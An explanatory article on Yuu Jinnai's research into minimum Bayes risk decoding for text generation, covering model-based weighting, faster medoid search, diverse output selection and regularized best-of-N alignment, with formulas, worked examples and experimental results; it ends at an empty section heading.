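# Yuu Jinnai's research on minimum Bayes risk decoding and alignment at decoding time

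## How minimum Bayes risk decoding chooses among sampled outputs

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding chooses one text from many that a language model has generated for the same input. It compares the texts with one another and returns the one most similar, on average, to the rest. The rule comes from statistical decision theory, and engineers used it in speech recognition and machine translation long before today's language models.

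Yuu Jinnai, a researcher at CyberAgent AI Lab, the research arm of a Tokyo internet company, has written a series of papers on minimum Bayes risk decoding. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2023) improved its use of the model's probabilities in *Model-Based Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Text Generation* (preprint November 2023, ICML 2024). Jinnai and Ariu (2024) made it faster in *Hyperparameter-Free Approach for Faster Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (preprint January 2024, Findings of the ACL 2024). Jinnai, Honda and colleagues (2024) extended it to picking several different outputs in *Generating Diverse and High-Quality Texts by Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (preprint January 2024, Findings of the ACL 2024). Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2025) then applied it to alignment, the fitting of a model's behaviour to human preferences, in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk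 Objective for Language Model Alignment* (preprint April 2024, NAACL 2025).

### From probabilities to a text

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the input and the tokens so far. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Decoding is the procedure that turns these probabilities into an output, such as a translation or a caption.

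The simplest procedure is sampling, which draws each token at random, in proportion to its probability, until it draws a special end token. Different runs usually produce different texts. Many experiments use a variant called epsilon sampling, which excludes any token whose probability falls below a small threshold.

Sampling leaves the output to chance. The alternative is maximum a posteriori (MAP) decoding, which looks for the single most probable text. No computer can do this by checking every text. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) point out in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* that, with a vocabulary of 32,000 words, there are more possible translations of twenty words or fewer than atoms in the observable universe.

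Practical systems therefore approximate the search, usually with beam search, which builds texts from left to right and keeps only a fixed number of partial texts, called the beam width. At each step, it extends every partial text with every possible next token and keeps only the most probable results, up to the beam width. It stops when the most probable text it has kept has reached its end token.

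### Why the most probable text can be a bad one

Stahlberg and Byrne wanted to know what a perfect search would return. Every added token lowers a text's probability, so their search could abandon a partial translation once it became less probable than the best complete translation found so far. This saved enough computation to find a model's most probable German translation for each of 2,169 English sentences.

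For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable output was the empty string. On BLEU, a measure of how many short word sequences an output shares with a human translation, exact search scored 2.1 out of 100, while beam search with a width of ten scored 30.3. Beam search scored higher because it missed the most probable translation for 57.7% of the sentences. Even when Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be longer than a quarter of the source sentence, many of the most probable translations allowed were less than half its length.

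Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, put much of the blame on the decision to look for the most probable text, rather than on the model. A sentence has many acceptable translations that differ slightly in wording or order, and the probability is spread thinly across them. Eikema and Aziz drew 1,000 samples per sentence from models for six translation directions. On the test data, the distinct translations among those samples covered on average 6.9% to 9.1% of the total probability between English and German, and less than 1% between English and Nepali or Sinhala.

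The model rarely sampled the empty string. Depending on the translation direction, between 2.8% and 33.3% of test inputs produced it, and those inputs produced it about once in 1,000 draws. So the most probable output can still be one the model almost never generates. The model is still flawed, because a good translation model should not give the empty string a higher probability than every real translation. But the result suggests looking for information in the whole distribution of samples rather than in the single most probable output.

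### Deriving the rule

Even perfect probabilities are not enough to decide what to do, because consequences matter too. In the lecture slides *Introduction to Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Jinnai uses the example of an unfamiliar animal that is most likely a cat but might be a bear cub with its mother nearby. A person who acts on the most probable answer would pet it, while one who also weighs the consequences of each possibility would pull the child back and take a closer look. MBR applies the second kind of reasoning to text.

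Minimum Bayes risk decoding needs a utility function, u(h, y), which scores how good an output h would be if y were the right answer. In practice this is a measure of similarity, such as BLEU or a neural network trained on human ratings of translations. The output h is called a candidate, and the text it is compared with, y, is called a reference.

Jinnai and colleagues set out the derivation in the model-based paper. It starts from an ideal. Different people would write different good translations of an input x, each with some probability P_human(y | x). The best candidate is the one with the highest expected utility over everything people might write:

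score(h) = Σ_y P_human(y | x) · u(h, y)

Nobody knows the human distribution, so MBR puts the model's distribution in its place:

score(h) = Σ_y P_model(y | x) · u(h, y)

This substitution is reasonable to the extent that the model generates what people would write, but the rule does not check whether it does. Jinnai (2026) points out in *Re-evaluating Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Automated Speech Recognition Tasks* that if a model tends to produce texts that are too short, MBR will pick a text from the middle of that distribution and leave the bias uncorrected.

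The sum still runs over every possible text, which is out of reach. The other substitution replaces it with an average over N references, y_1 to y_N, sampled from the model:

score(h) ≈ (1/N) · Σ_i u(h, y_i)

MBR decoding returns the candidate with the highest average utility over the references. Usually the same N samples serve as both candidates and references. The model's probabilities no longer appear in the formula, but they still influence the choice, because a more probable text tends to appear more often among the samples and each copy counts. The "risk" in the method's name is expected loss, so minimizing risk is equivalent to maximizing expected utility.

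In *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) examined how well the average approximates the sum. They proved that, under certain assumptions, the rule approaches the optimal choice with high probability at a rate of 1/√N, where N is the number of samples, so halving the error takes four times as many samples.

### A worked example

Suppose a model has produced three answers, A, B and C, once each. A and B are close, with a utility of 0.8. The utility is 0.6 between A and C, 0.3 between B and C, and 1 between each answer and itself.

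| Candidate | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.8 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.63 |

MBR chooses A because A has something in common with both of the others. A is the medoid, the member of the set closest on average to the rest. The model's probabilities for the three answers don't affect this choice. If C were ten times as probable as A, MAP decoding would select C over A, but MBR with these three samples would still return A.

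Repeated draws can change the result. With two copies of B in the sample, A still leads by 0.80 to 0.78, but with three copies, B leads by 0.82 to 0.80. Probability affects the scores only through how often each output is drawn, which is a crude measure of probability when almost every sample is different. In the experiments by Eikema and Aziz, all 1,000 samples were different for more than 80% of the test sentences in three of the six translation directions.

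MAP decoding is a special case of the same rule. If the utility is 1 when two texts match exactly and 0 otherwise, a candidate's expected utility is its probability. Kumar and Byrne (2004), in *Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding for Statistical Machine Translation*, describe this as a very harsh standard, since a good translation that differs from the reference by one word scores no higher than a hopeless one. A utility that gives partial credit for similarity avoids this problem. It also gives the empty string a low average utility, even when that is the most probable output, because the empty string resembles none of the other samples.

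### Scoring by agreement and scoring by reward

Best-of-N sampling, a common method in alignment, draws N responses from a language model and returns the one with the highest score. The scores usually come from a reward model, which is trained on human preferences. MBR decoding also returns the highest-scoring sample, but it scores samples by their agreement with one another, so it needs no data about what people prefer.

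Both methods leave the language model's weights unchanged, unlike reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In standard RLHF, developers train a reward model on people's choices between responses, then adjust the language model so that its responses receive higher rewards. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model without a separate reward model, using pairs of responses to make the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one. The 2025 paper by Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues adds the MBR score to best-of-N sampling to guard against responses that score highly because of the reward model's errors.

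### The record against beam search

Vaibhava Goel and William Byrne proposed MBR for speech recognition in 2000, and Kumar and Byrne applied it to translation in 2004. For each Chinese sentence, Kumar and Byrne took the 1,000 best English translations from an existing system, rather than random samples, and weighted them by their probabilities. They then looked for what they called a "consensus translation", the one closest on average to all the likely ones.

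The sampled version of MBR for neural translation draws heavily on work by Eikema and Aziz, whose first results were mixed. They drew 30 samples per sentence and used METEOR, another measure of overlap with a human translation, as the utility function. On test data, MBR averaged 28.8 on METEOR across the six translation directions, and beam search averaged 28.6. MBR scored higher for Nepali and Sinhala (26.0 against 24.3), where training data were scarce and the models less certain, and lower for German (34.4 against 37.1). Even this comparison somewhat favors MBR, because they used METEOR both to choose the outputs and to grade them.

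The samples in Eikema and Aziz's experiments included good translations. A single random sample scored 22.4 on average, while picking the best of 30 by comparing them with the human translation would have scored 32.0. MBR recovered about two thirds of that difference. Later work did better with stronger utility functions, and many entries to the 2024 round of WMT, the field's main translation competition, used MBR.

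In the 2026 speech-recognition study, the latest test against beam search, Jinnai found that MBR did better in most settings. On clean English recordings, the largest model of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognizer, had a word error rate of 2.9% with MBR over 64 samples and 3.6% at best with beam search, and four samples were enough for MBR to beat beam search on all the Whisper models. MBR did much worse than beam search on noisy recordings of meetings (56.8% against 38.0%). Jinnai suggests that this is probably in part because one wrong word in a very short utterance can reduce the BLEU utility to zero, which leaves MBR no basis for choosing among the outputs.

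About a hundred samples can be enough for MBR to beat beam search, even though the number of possible texts has no limit. Jinnai calls the reason "still an open question", despite the convergence result. Comparing every sample with every other takes about 4,000 evaluations of the utility function for 64 samples, and four times that for 128. Jinnai estimates that MBR is 10 to 100 times slower than beam search. Drawing fewer samples would reduce the computation, but Jinnai and colleagues warn in the model-based paper that an average over a small sample can be far from the expected utility it is meant to estimate.

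## Model-based MBR: weighting samples by the model's own probability

Ordinary MBR decoding uses the model's probabilities only indirectly, through how often each text appears among the samples. Jinnai and colleagues proposed weighting the samples directly by those probabilities, a method they call model-based MBR (MBMBR).

### Two sets of weights for the same samples

Both methods score a candidate by a weighted average of its utility against the references. Ordinary MBR uses a Monte Carlo estimate, which weights each distinct text by its share of the draws. Model-based MBR removes the duplicates and weights each remaining text by the model's probability for it:

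score(h) = Σ_{y in R} P_model(y | x) · u(h, y)

Here R is the set of distinct texts in the sample. Scaling the weights to add up to 1 does not change which candidate is selected.

Jinnai and colleagues illustrate the difference with five sampled translations of a sentence about telling the truth. The five samples include three distinct translations, which differ only in their opening words. The model assigns these three a total probability of 0.5 and the remaining 0.5 to texts that were not sampled.

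| Opening words | Model probability | Times drawn | Monte Carlo weight | Model-based weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "But telling" | 0.3 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| "However, telling" | 0.1 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| "But to tell" | 0.1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The version with "But telling" is three times as probable as the one with "However", but each happened to be sampled twice, so counting gives them equal weight. Model-based weighting gives the first version three times the weight of the second.

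To measure how far a set of weights p lies from the model's distribution P, the paper uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(p‖P) = Σ_y p(y) · log( p(y) / P(y) )

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as p puts more weight on texts than P does. In the example, it is 0.808 for the Monte Carlo weights and 0.693 for the model-based weights.

Kumar and Byrne had already used probability weighting in 2004, on lists of high-probability translations. Jinnai and colleagues applied it to random samples, which takes almost no extra computation because sampling already produces the probabilities. The method in their paper still compares the samples with one another and changes only the weights. Jinnai's project page, *Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Text Generation*, instead describes the method as training a small neural network to predict expected utility and so reduce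 the number of comparisons, but the paper contains no such network.

### How close the weights come to the model's distribution

Theorem 4.1 of the paper states that, of all ways to weight the sampled texts, the model-based weights have the smallest KL divergence from the model's distribution. If C is the total probability the model gives to the distinct sampled texts, the divergence is at least −log C for any weights on those texts. The model-based weights reach this minimum because each is the model's probability multiplied by the same factor, 1/C. In the example, C is 0.5, so every weight is double the model's probability and the divergence is log 2, or 0.693. Monte Carlo weights reach the minimum only if the sample counts are exactly proportional to the model's probabilities.

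In a simulation with 500 possible outcomes and a known distribution, Jinnai and colleagues measured an average divergence of 0.183 for Monte Carlo weights and 0.069 for model-based ones. On real translation, summarization and captioning data, the Monte Carlo estimate needed about twice as many samples as the model-based estimate to reach the same divergence.

Lemma 4.3 shows that the error in a candidate's expected utility is at most u_max · √(2·D(p‖P)), where D(p‖P) is the divergence and u_max is the largest absolute value of the utility function. Model-based weights therefore lower the bound on the error, but they don't necessarily lower the error itself, and a method with a lower bound can still choose the worse candidate.

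The ceiling can also be higher than any possible error. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, no error can exceed 1, but in the worked example the ceiling is 1.18 for the model-based weights and 1.27 for the Monte Carlo weights. The model-based ceiling drops below 1 only when the samples cover more than about 61% of the model's probability. The 1,000 samples that Eikema and Aziz drew covered less than 10% on average in every translation direction.

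Jinnai and colleagues also checked the connection on German–English translation, where lower divergence tended to go with higher BLEU scores. But they varied the divergence by drawing between 4 and 256 samples, and a larger sample also provides more candidates to choose from, so the correlation is weak evidence that divergence itself matters.

Both results measure the distance to the model's distribution, not to human preferences, so better weights can also reproduce the model's faults more closely.

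### When one sample takes nearly all the weight

In the earlier example with answers A, B and C, ordinary MBR returned A no matter how probable C was. Model-based MBR returns C instead if A and B are equally probable and C is more than 2.25 times as probable as either.

A ratio of 2.25 is tiny between whole texts. In an invented example, not from the paper, three long outputs have log-probabilities (natural logarithms) of −40, −45 and −50. Each step of 5 makes a text about 148 times less probable, so the model-based weights are about 0.993, 0.007 and 0.00005, whereas ordinary MBR would give each text a weight of one third. With the model-based weights, every candidate's score is almost exactly its similarity to the most probable sample, and the candidate most similar to that sample is normally the sample itself. The rule therefore nearly reduces to MAP decoding restricted to the sampled texts.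 Gaps of this size arise easily, because a 50-token text falls that far behind another if its tokens are about 10% less probable on average.

Part of the problem is that the method counts probability twice. In a small sample, a text that is twice as probable as another is about twice as likely to appear at all. Model-based MBR then gives it twice the weight, so on average it has about four times the influence. The Monte Carlo estimate does not have this bias when the samples come from the model's full distribution. This does not contradict Theorem 4.1, which is about the best weights for a given set of texts and does not average over the sets that sampling might produce.

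Jinnai and colleagues discuss a related problem, length bias. Models tend to give short texts too much probability, so weighting samples by probability favors short ones. On XSum, a set of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, the summaries chosen by ordinary MBR averaged 87% of the length of the human ones, while those chosen by model-based MBR averaged 78%.

Their correction multiplies each weight by e to the power of the text's length, ℓ(y):

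score(h) = Σ_{y in R} e^ℓ(y) · P_model(y | x) · u(h, y)

This correction would exactly cancel the bias if the model's probability were proportional to the human one times e^−ℓ(y), meaning that each token made a text too improbable by another factor of e, about 2.72. Jinnai and colleagues assume this rate instead of estimating it from data. On XSum, the correction brought the average length back to 85%. It can overshoot, because any token with a probability above about 37% now increases a text's weight, which favours longer texts when the model is confident. If all the samples have the same length, the correction changes nothing, so one sample can still have nearly all the weight.

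### Gains in translation, and some large losses elsewhere

Most of the models in the experiments date from 2019 to 2023. The utility function was BERTScore, which uses a neural network to match the words of two texts by their meaning in context. Jinnai and colleagues used the first 1,000 inputs of most datasets. They scored the chosen outputs by word overlap with human-written texts, using BLEU for translations and captions and ROUGE-L for summaries.

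The largest comparison covered translation from German and Russian into English, with four sampling methods and seven sample sizes from 4 to 256, for 56 settings in total. By the paper's count, model-based MBR scored higher than ordinary MBR in 43 of them, and the length-corrected version did so in 47. The gains were mostly larger with fewer samples. For German with epsilon sampling, BLEU rose from 31.26 to 32.01 with 4 samples and from 32.79 to 34.09 with 8, but only from 35.77 to 35.86 with 256. This fits the method's purpose, since counts become more informative as the sample grows.

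Of the 13 settings in which the uncorrected version did not win, 12 used ancestral sampling, which draws from the model's full distribution without excluding improbable tokens. Jinnai and colleagues attribute the method's failures in general to low-quality samples. Of the four sampling methods, only ancestral sampling also makes the Monte Carlo estimate unbiased, so a correction has less room to improve ordinary MBR there.

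Results on other tasks were more uneven. These are the scores with 64 samples and epsilon sampling:

| Task | Ordinary MBR | Model-based | With length correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| German–English translation (BLEU) | 35.43 | 35.95 | 35.61 |
| French–English translation, prompted language model (BLEU) | 29.43 | 29.25 | 29.51 |
| XSum, news summaries (ROUGE-L) | 35.90 | 35.51 | 36.18 |
| SAMSum, chat summaries (ROUGE-L) | 33.03 | 34.50 | 33.14 |
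| MS COCO, image captions (BLEU) | 33.24 | 34.96 | 33.99 |
| nocaps, image captions (BLEU) | 31.42 | 27.27 | 32.68 |
| E2E, restaurant descriptions from data (BLEU) | 22.30 | 16.07 | 22.03 |

On E2E, the uncorrected method's score fell from 17.79 with 4 samples to 16.07 with 64. Jinnai and colleagues suspect that the generated sentences were too poor for MBR to work properly, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because the length-corrected version chose from the same sentences and scored almost as well as ordinary MBR. A preference for short texts seems a likelier cause of most of the loss. Length correction does not always close the gap with ordinary MBR, however. On MS COCO with ancestral sampling and 64 samples, ordinary MBR scored 31.55, the model-based version 27.59 and the corrected one 29.52.

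The length-corrected version looks like the safer choice, since in every row of the table it either beats ordinary MBR or stays within half a point of it. However, the experiments do not test returning the most probable sample, so they cannot show how much of the gain comes from better-weighted agreement and how much from moving towards that sample. Ordinary MBR is also a modest baseline here. Jinnai and colleagues cite a BLEU score of 40.8 on German–English translation for beam search with reranking, which reorders the search's outputs. That score is nearly five points above any that MBR achieved, though it comes from an earlier paper on the translation system and not from a run on the same 1,000 inputs.

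### Which utility functions benefit

The effect of model-based weighting also depends on the utility function. When Jinnai and colleagues replaced BERTScore with COMET-22, a neural measure of translation quality, the model-based version gained about a tenth of a point in both German–English and Russian–English translation (85.75 to 85.84 and 85.37 to 85.44). With BLEURT-20, another neural measure, it lost more than a point in each (28.31 to 26.92 and 31.14 to 29.42). Length correction recovered most of the loss in German and all of it in Russian. Each test used the same measure to select the outputs and to score them.

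Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) studied this dependence more systematically in *Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* by splitting the MBR score into four factors and varying the strength of each. Two factors measure how well a candidate and a reference match, one in each direction. The other two, called priors, set how much weight a candidate or a reference gets before the comparison. They equate the reference prior with the probabilities in model-based MBR.

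Sakai and colleagues tested exponents from 0 to 2 for each factor on 12 translation test sets, with 256 samples per sentence. Strengthening the reference prior steadily improved results when the utility function was BLEU or BERTScore. With COMET and chrF, which measures overlap in short sequences of characters, the effect varied, and in some settings a weaker prior gave better results. Results with BERTScore also improved steadily on summarization and captioning, so they conclude that the utility function matters more than the task.

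Sakai and colleagues use this to explain a conflict in the literature. Follow-up experiments by Hiroyuki Deguchi and colleagues in 2024 found that ordinary MBR often beat the model-based version, but Sakai and colleagues point out that those experiments did not include BERTScore. The explanation is plausible but indirect. In their derivation, a reference's prior is its share of the total utility, so a reference that resembles many candidates gets more weight, regardless of the model's probability for the text. Their results are therefore better evidence for weighting references unequally than for weighting them by the model's probabilities.

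### How the error of ordinary MBR shrinks with more samples

Better weights are one way to improve the estimate, and more samples are another. The 2025 convergence result by Ichihara and colleagues concerns the second, for ordinary MBR with Monte Carlo weights. They measure the error of MBR as regret, the difference in expected utility between the best possible text and the one MBR chooses, both judged against the distribution of texts that people would write. With probability at least 1 − δ, for n samples,

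regret ≤ 3·√(log(1/δ) / n) + (36/n)·√(d·log d) + 2·W(P_human, P_model)

The first term gives the 1/√n rate, and the second shrinks faster. W is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. W does not depend on n, so if the model's distribution differs from people's, the guarantee allows for an error that more sampling cannot remove. The result for model-based MBR has no such term because its target is the model's distribution.

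The theorem assumes that the utility of two texts is the inner product of their embeddings, which are lists of d numbers that represent the texts. Ichihara and colleagues count BERTScore, but not COMET, among the functions that satisfy this. They also assume that similar references give similar utilities. Their analysis covers ordinary random sampling and sampling at different temperatures, but not epsilon sampling, which most of the model-based experiments used. If the utility function only approximates the right one, a further error remains however many samples there are.

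They also derived a bound for MAP decoding that uses samples to estimate which text is most probable. This bound shrinks at the same 1/√n rate, but with a larger constant on that term, so they conclude that MBR tends to converge faster in several cases. The comparison is loose because it compares two upper bounds, and because the regret of MAP decoding is a difference in probability rather than utility.

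The constants are too large for the guarantee to explain why MBR works with the sample sizes people use. Utilities in the theorem lie between 0 and 1, so regret cannot exceed 1. Even with d = 4, the smallest value the theorem covers and the one used in the paper's simulations, the second term is about 1.3 for 64 samples. With 768-dimensional embeddings, a common size, bringing that term below 1 takes about 2,600 samples.

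## Finding the central output faster, and choosing several different ones

MBR only has to identify the best candidate, not score every candidate accurately. Jinnai and Ariu used this to cut the number of comparisons by treating the choice as finding the medoid of the samples, a problem that already had fast algorithms.

### MBR as a search for the medoid

A medoid, the member of a set closest on average to the rest, suits texts better than a mean does, since nobody can average two sentences. To turn MBR into a medoid problem, let the distance be minus the utility, d(h, y) = −u(h, y). Then

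argmin_h Σ_y d(h, y) = argmax_h Σ_y u(h, y)

The right-hand side is the ordinary MBR rule, because dividing the sum by N does not change which output is chosen. Negative distances are not a problem, since adding the same constant to all of them makes them positive and keeps their order.

Physical distance is the same in both directions, and a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Jinnai notes that utility functions often lack these properties, so the "center" is only an intuition. The equivalence is still exact, and the algorithm that Jinnai and Ariu borrowed needs neither property. They also show that the equivalence holds when the candidates and references are different sets.

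### Pruning by confidence

Ordinary MBR spends as many comparisons on candidates with little chance of winning as on the best ones.

In *Faster Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding with Confidence-based Pruning*, Cheng and Vlachos (2023) proposed dropping such candidates early. Their method scores every candidate against a few references and finds the current leader. It draws 500 new sets from those references, with repetition allowed, and counts how often each candidate matches or beats the leader. At a confidence threshold of 0.99, it drops any candidate that does so in no more than 1% of the sets. It then doubles the number of references and repeats these steps with the remaining candidates.

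On German–English translation with COMET as the utility function, pruning reduced the comparisons per sentence from 65,082 to 3,831 without changing the average COMET score of 78.37. The running time for 100 sentences fell less, from 398 to 211 seconds, because the program still had to generate the texts and compute their embeddings. Beam search took 27 seconds for the same task.

The method has settings to tune, mainly the confidence threshold and the number of references in the first round. Cheng and Vlachos call the number of references "pivotal", because a small first sample can eliminate the true winner, and they chose it using validation data. Jinnai and Ariu add that the best settings depend on how much speed the user wants, and that the user cannot fix the number of comparisons in advance.

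### Halving the candidates within a budget

Adaptive MBR (AMBR) starts from a budget T, the maximum number of comparisons. It uses correlated sequential halving, an algorithm for large datasets from Baharav and Tse's *Ultra Fast Medoid Identification via Correlated Sequential Halving* (2019). The algorithm divides the budget equally among log₂ N rounds. In each round, it scores the remaining candidates against some references and drops the lower-scoring half. The next round has half as many candidates, so it can compare each one with twice as many references.

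With 8 samples and a budget of 24, there are three rounds with up to 8 comparisons each:

| Round | Candidates | References for each | New comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Adaptive MBR selects the better of the last two candidates. It makes 16 comparisons in total, whereas ordinary MBR would make 64. The total is also below the budget because adaptive MBR keeps its earlier results and computes only the comparisons with the new references.

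"Correlated" here means that all candidates in a round are scored against the same references. If each candidate were scored against a different random reference, a good candidate could score below a worse one because its reference was a strange text. A strange text shared by all candidates tends to lower all their scores together, so it distorts the ranking less.

Baharav and Tse tested the algorithm on sets of up to 109,000 cells, described by their gene activity, and found the medoid with about two comparisons per cell. The algorithm can't reduce the number of comparisons nearly as much in MBR decoding, because the sets are small. Each candidate needs at least one comparison, so with 128 samples the reduction can't exceed a factor of about 128.

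Jinnai and Ariu call the method "hyperparameter-free" because it has no schedule or threshold to tune. The user still has to choose the budget and the number of samples. In their tests with a fixed budget, drawing more samples helped only if the budget was large enough. They suggest running the algorithm with one budget, then with double that budget, and stopping if the answer stays the same, but they did not test this.

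### The guarantee and the version tested

Baharav and Tse proved that their algorithm finds the medoid with a probability of at least

1 − 3·log N · exp(−C·T / log N)

provided that T is at least N·log N. The constant C depends on the samples and the utility function, and it is small when other candidates are almost as central as the medoid. The guarantee is about finding the sample that full MBR would choose, so it says nothing about whether that sample is a good text.

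The proof covers a variant that discards its old comparisons at the start of each round. Jinnai and Ariu tested the version that keeps them. They expect this version to do better because it bases each score on more comparisons, and they know of no counterexample, but they have no proof.

The theorem also doesn't cover the smallest budget in their experiments, which is 1/32 of the full number of comparisons. For 128 samples, that budget is 508 comparisons, while N·log N is 896. At that budget, the published schedule uses a single reference for the first two rounds, so it eliminates 96 of the 128 candidates by their similarity to one random sample.

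### How much adaptive MBR saves

Even so, that budget worked fairly well. The table shows COMET scores for German–English translation on the WMT 2021 test set, with 128 samples per sentence. Jinnai and Ariu used the test results to choose the pruning settings separately for each budget, so the pruning column shows the best score among the settings they tried.

| Share of full comparisons | Adaptive MBR | Best-tuned pruning |
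|---|---|---|
| 1/32 | 63.81 | 62.14 |
| 1/16 | 64.23 | 64.21 |
| 1/8 | 64.42 | 64.56 |
| 1/4 | 64.53 | 64.59 |
| 1/2 | 64.55 | 64.58 |

Greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step, scored 56.84. Adaptive MBR therefore kept most of MBR's gain over greedy decoding while using 1/32 of the comparisons. The experiment used COMET both to select and to score the translations. This suits a test of how closely a shortcut reproduces full MBR, but it exaggerates the lead over greedy decoding.

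Adaptive MBR has a clear advantage only at the smallest budget. The case against pruning also looks weaker here than Jinnai and Ariu suggest, because one pruning setting, with a single reference in the first round and a threshold of 0.80, came within 0.03 points of the best pruning score at every budget. On summarization and captioning, adaptive MBR beat every pruning setting they tried at budgets up to 1/4. Jinnai and Ariu suspect that pruning needs different settings for those tasks.

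Running time fell by less than the number of comparisons did. For 1,000 German sentences and a budget of 1/8, the time spent on the utility function fell from 123,471 to 50,740 seconds. Generating the samples took another 41,964 seconds in both cases, so the whole run was about 1.8 times faster. COMET computes an embedding for each text, which the program can store and reuse, so the time spent on the utility function does not fall in proportion to the number of comparisons.

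With recent translation models, generating samples takes an even larger share of the total time. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested three language models with up to 512 candidates per sentence in *Quit While You're Ahead*, and confidence-based pruning made the whole process only 1.02 to 1.05 times faster. They did not test adaptive MBR, but it also generates every sample before it saves any time, so its speedup would probably be limited in the same way.

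Their own method, QUIT, generates eight candidates at a time and stops once the best MBR score has nearly stopped changing. At the middle setting, it ran 1.47 to 2.66 times faster than full MBR with almost the same translation quality. Adaptive MBR should still help when each comparison takes a lot of computation, for example when the utility function is a large neural network. Jinnai and Ariu also tried it with a utility function that included a reward model.

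### Choosing a set of outputs

Some applications need several outputs, such as when a second system will choose among them or an image needs more than one caption. Taking the k candidates with the highest MBR scores tends to produce similar texts, because texts near the center tend to resemble one another. Jinnai, Honda and colleagues give an example in which the top four MBR translations of a German headline are all "Beautiful Munich 2018: Beautiful Munch 2018 in Hvar: Nine Dates".

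Their diverse MBR (DMBR) scores a whole set H of k outputs and subtracts a penalty for similarity within it:

score(H) = Σ_{h in H} (1/N)·Σ_i u(h, y_i) − (λ/k)·Σ_{h in H} Σ_{h′ in H, h′ ≠ h} u(h, h′)

The first part adds up the ordinary MBR scores. The second measures how similar each chosen output is to the others, and the weight λ sets how much that similarity counts.

Suppose the candidates X, Y and Z have expected utilities of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.70. X and Y are nearly the same, with a utility of 0.95 between them, while Z has a utility of 0.50 with each. For two outputs, the scores are:

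- X and Y: 1.59 − 0.95λ
- X and Z: 1.50 − 0.50λ
- Y and Z: 1.49 − 0.50λ

Without a penalty, the pair X and Y scores highest. Once λ passes 0.2, the pair X and Z scores highest, because its lower similarity outweighs the 0.09 loss in expected utility.

Finding the best set exactly is impractical, since there are over 10 million ways to choose four outputs from 128. Diverse MBR instead builds the set greedily, starting with the ordinary MBR choice and repeatedly adding the candidate that gives the enlarged set the highest score. Jinnai and colleagues cite a classic result that greedy selection reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score if λ is small enough that adding an output never lowers the total.

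That result requires diminishing returns, meaning that an output adds no more to the score of a large set than to the score of a smaller set inside it. The formula in their paper breaks this condition because it divides the penalty by the current size of the set, so a very different third output dilutes the penalty on two similar ones. Dividing by the final size k, as above, restores the condition and gives the same scores for complete sets.

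### Several medoids instead of one

Their other method, k-medoids MBR (KMBR), extends the medoid view directly. It looks for k centers such that the total distance from every sample to its nearest center is as small as possible:

H = argmin_H Σ_y min_{h in H} −u(h, y)

The paper prints "arg max" in this formula, but its prose describes minimizing the distance, and maximizing it would choose the least representative set. With k = 1, the method is ordinary MBR. The method has no penalty weight to keep the centers apart, because a second center close to the first would bring few samples nearer to a center. Finding the exact solution is again impractical, so Jinnai and colleagues use a standard approximate clustering algorithm.

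### Quality against diversity

The main comparison was with diverse beam search, which splits the beam into groups and penalizes overlap between them. The table shows results for four German–English translations per sentence. "Best BLEU" is the highest score among the four when compared with a human translation. Pairwise BLEU measures how much the four overlap, so lower values mean more diversity.

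| Method | Mean BLEU | Best BLEU | Pairwise BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon sampling | 27.11 | 38.06 | 34.13 |
| Beam search | 34.98 | 43.93 | 68.64 |
| Diverse beam search, penalty 1.0 | 32.52 | 43.71 | 52.01 |
| Top four by MBR | 35.17 | 39.20 | 75.14 |
| Diverse MBR, λ = 0.1 | 34.74 | 41.85 | 61.80 |
| Diverse MBR, λ = 0.3 | 32.03 | 43.51 | 40.74 |
| Diverse MBR, λ = 1.0 | 20.59 | 33.41 | 15.54 |
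| k-medoids MBR | 31.93 | 44.36 | 43.92 |

At about the same mean quality, diverse MBR with λ = 0.3 produced outputs that overlapped much less than those from diverse beam search. The difference was similar for image captions and for news summaries, where diverse MBR had a pairwise BLEU of 39.77 and diverse beam search had 51.45, at nearly equal ROUGE-L scores. But greater diversity did not guarantee a better best output, since the best from ordinary beam search scored higher than the best from diverse MBR at any weight. Only k-medoids MBR beat ordinary beam search on this measure, by less than half a point.

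A large penalty also favors mistakes, because a bad translation is usually unlike the others. For the Munich headline, the outputs of diverse MBR with λ = 0.5 included "Pretty Little Liars 2018: Prettiest Girls in Hvar". At λ = 1.0, the mean BLEU across the test set was down to 20.59, well below that of plain epsilon sampling.

Jinnai and colleagues also tested a prompted language model on writing questions about a paragraph and writing sentences from given words. On both tasks, diverse MBR had slightly worse pairwise BLEU than diverse beam search at similar quality, which they attribute to diverse beam search producing texts of more varied length. Pairwise BLEU seems to be a poor measure of diversity on the question task. Beam search and epsilon sampling scored almost the same (16.82 and 16.72), although the share of distinct two-word sequences was 0.36 for beam search and 0.75 for sampling.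 Diverse MBR did better than diverse beam search on the share of distinct two-word sequences.

With 128 samples, diverse MBR was roughly two to four times slower than diverse beam search. Both new methods require computing the utility for every pair of samples. The shortcut in adaptive MBR does not directly apply because it discards candidates far from the center, which a diverse set may need. Jinnai and colleagues used no human judges and did not test open-ended tasks.

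### When the center lies between good answers

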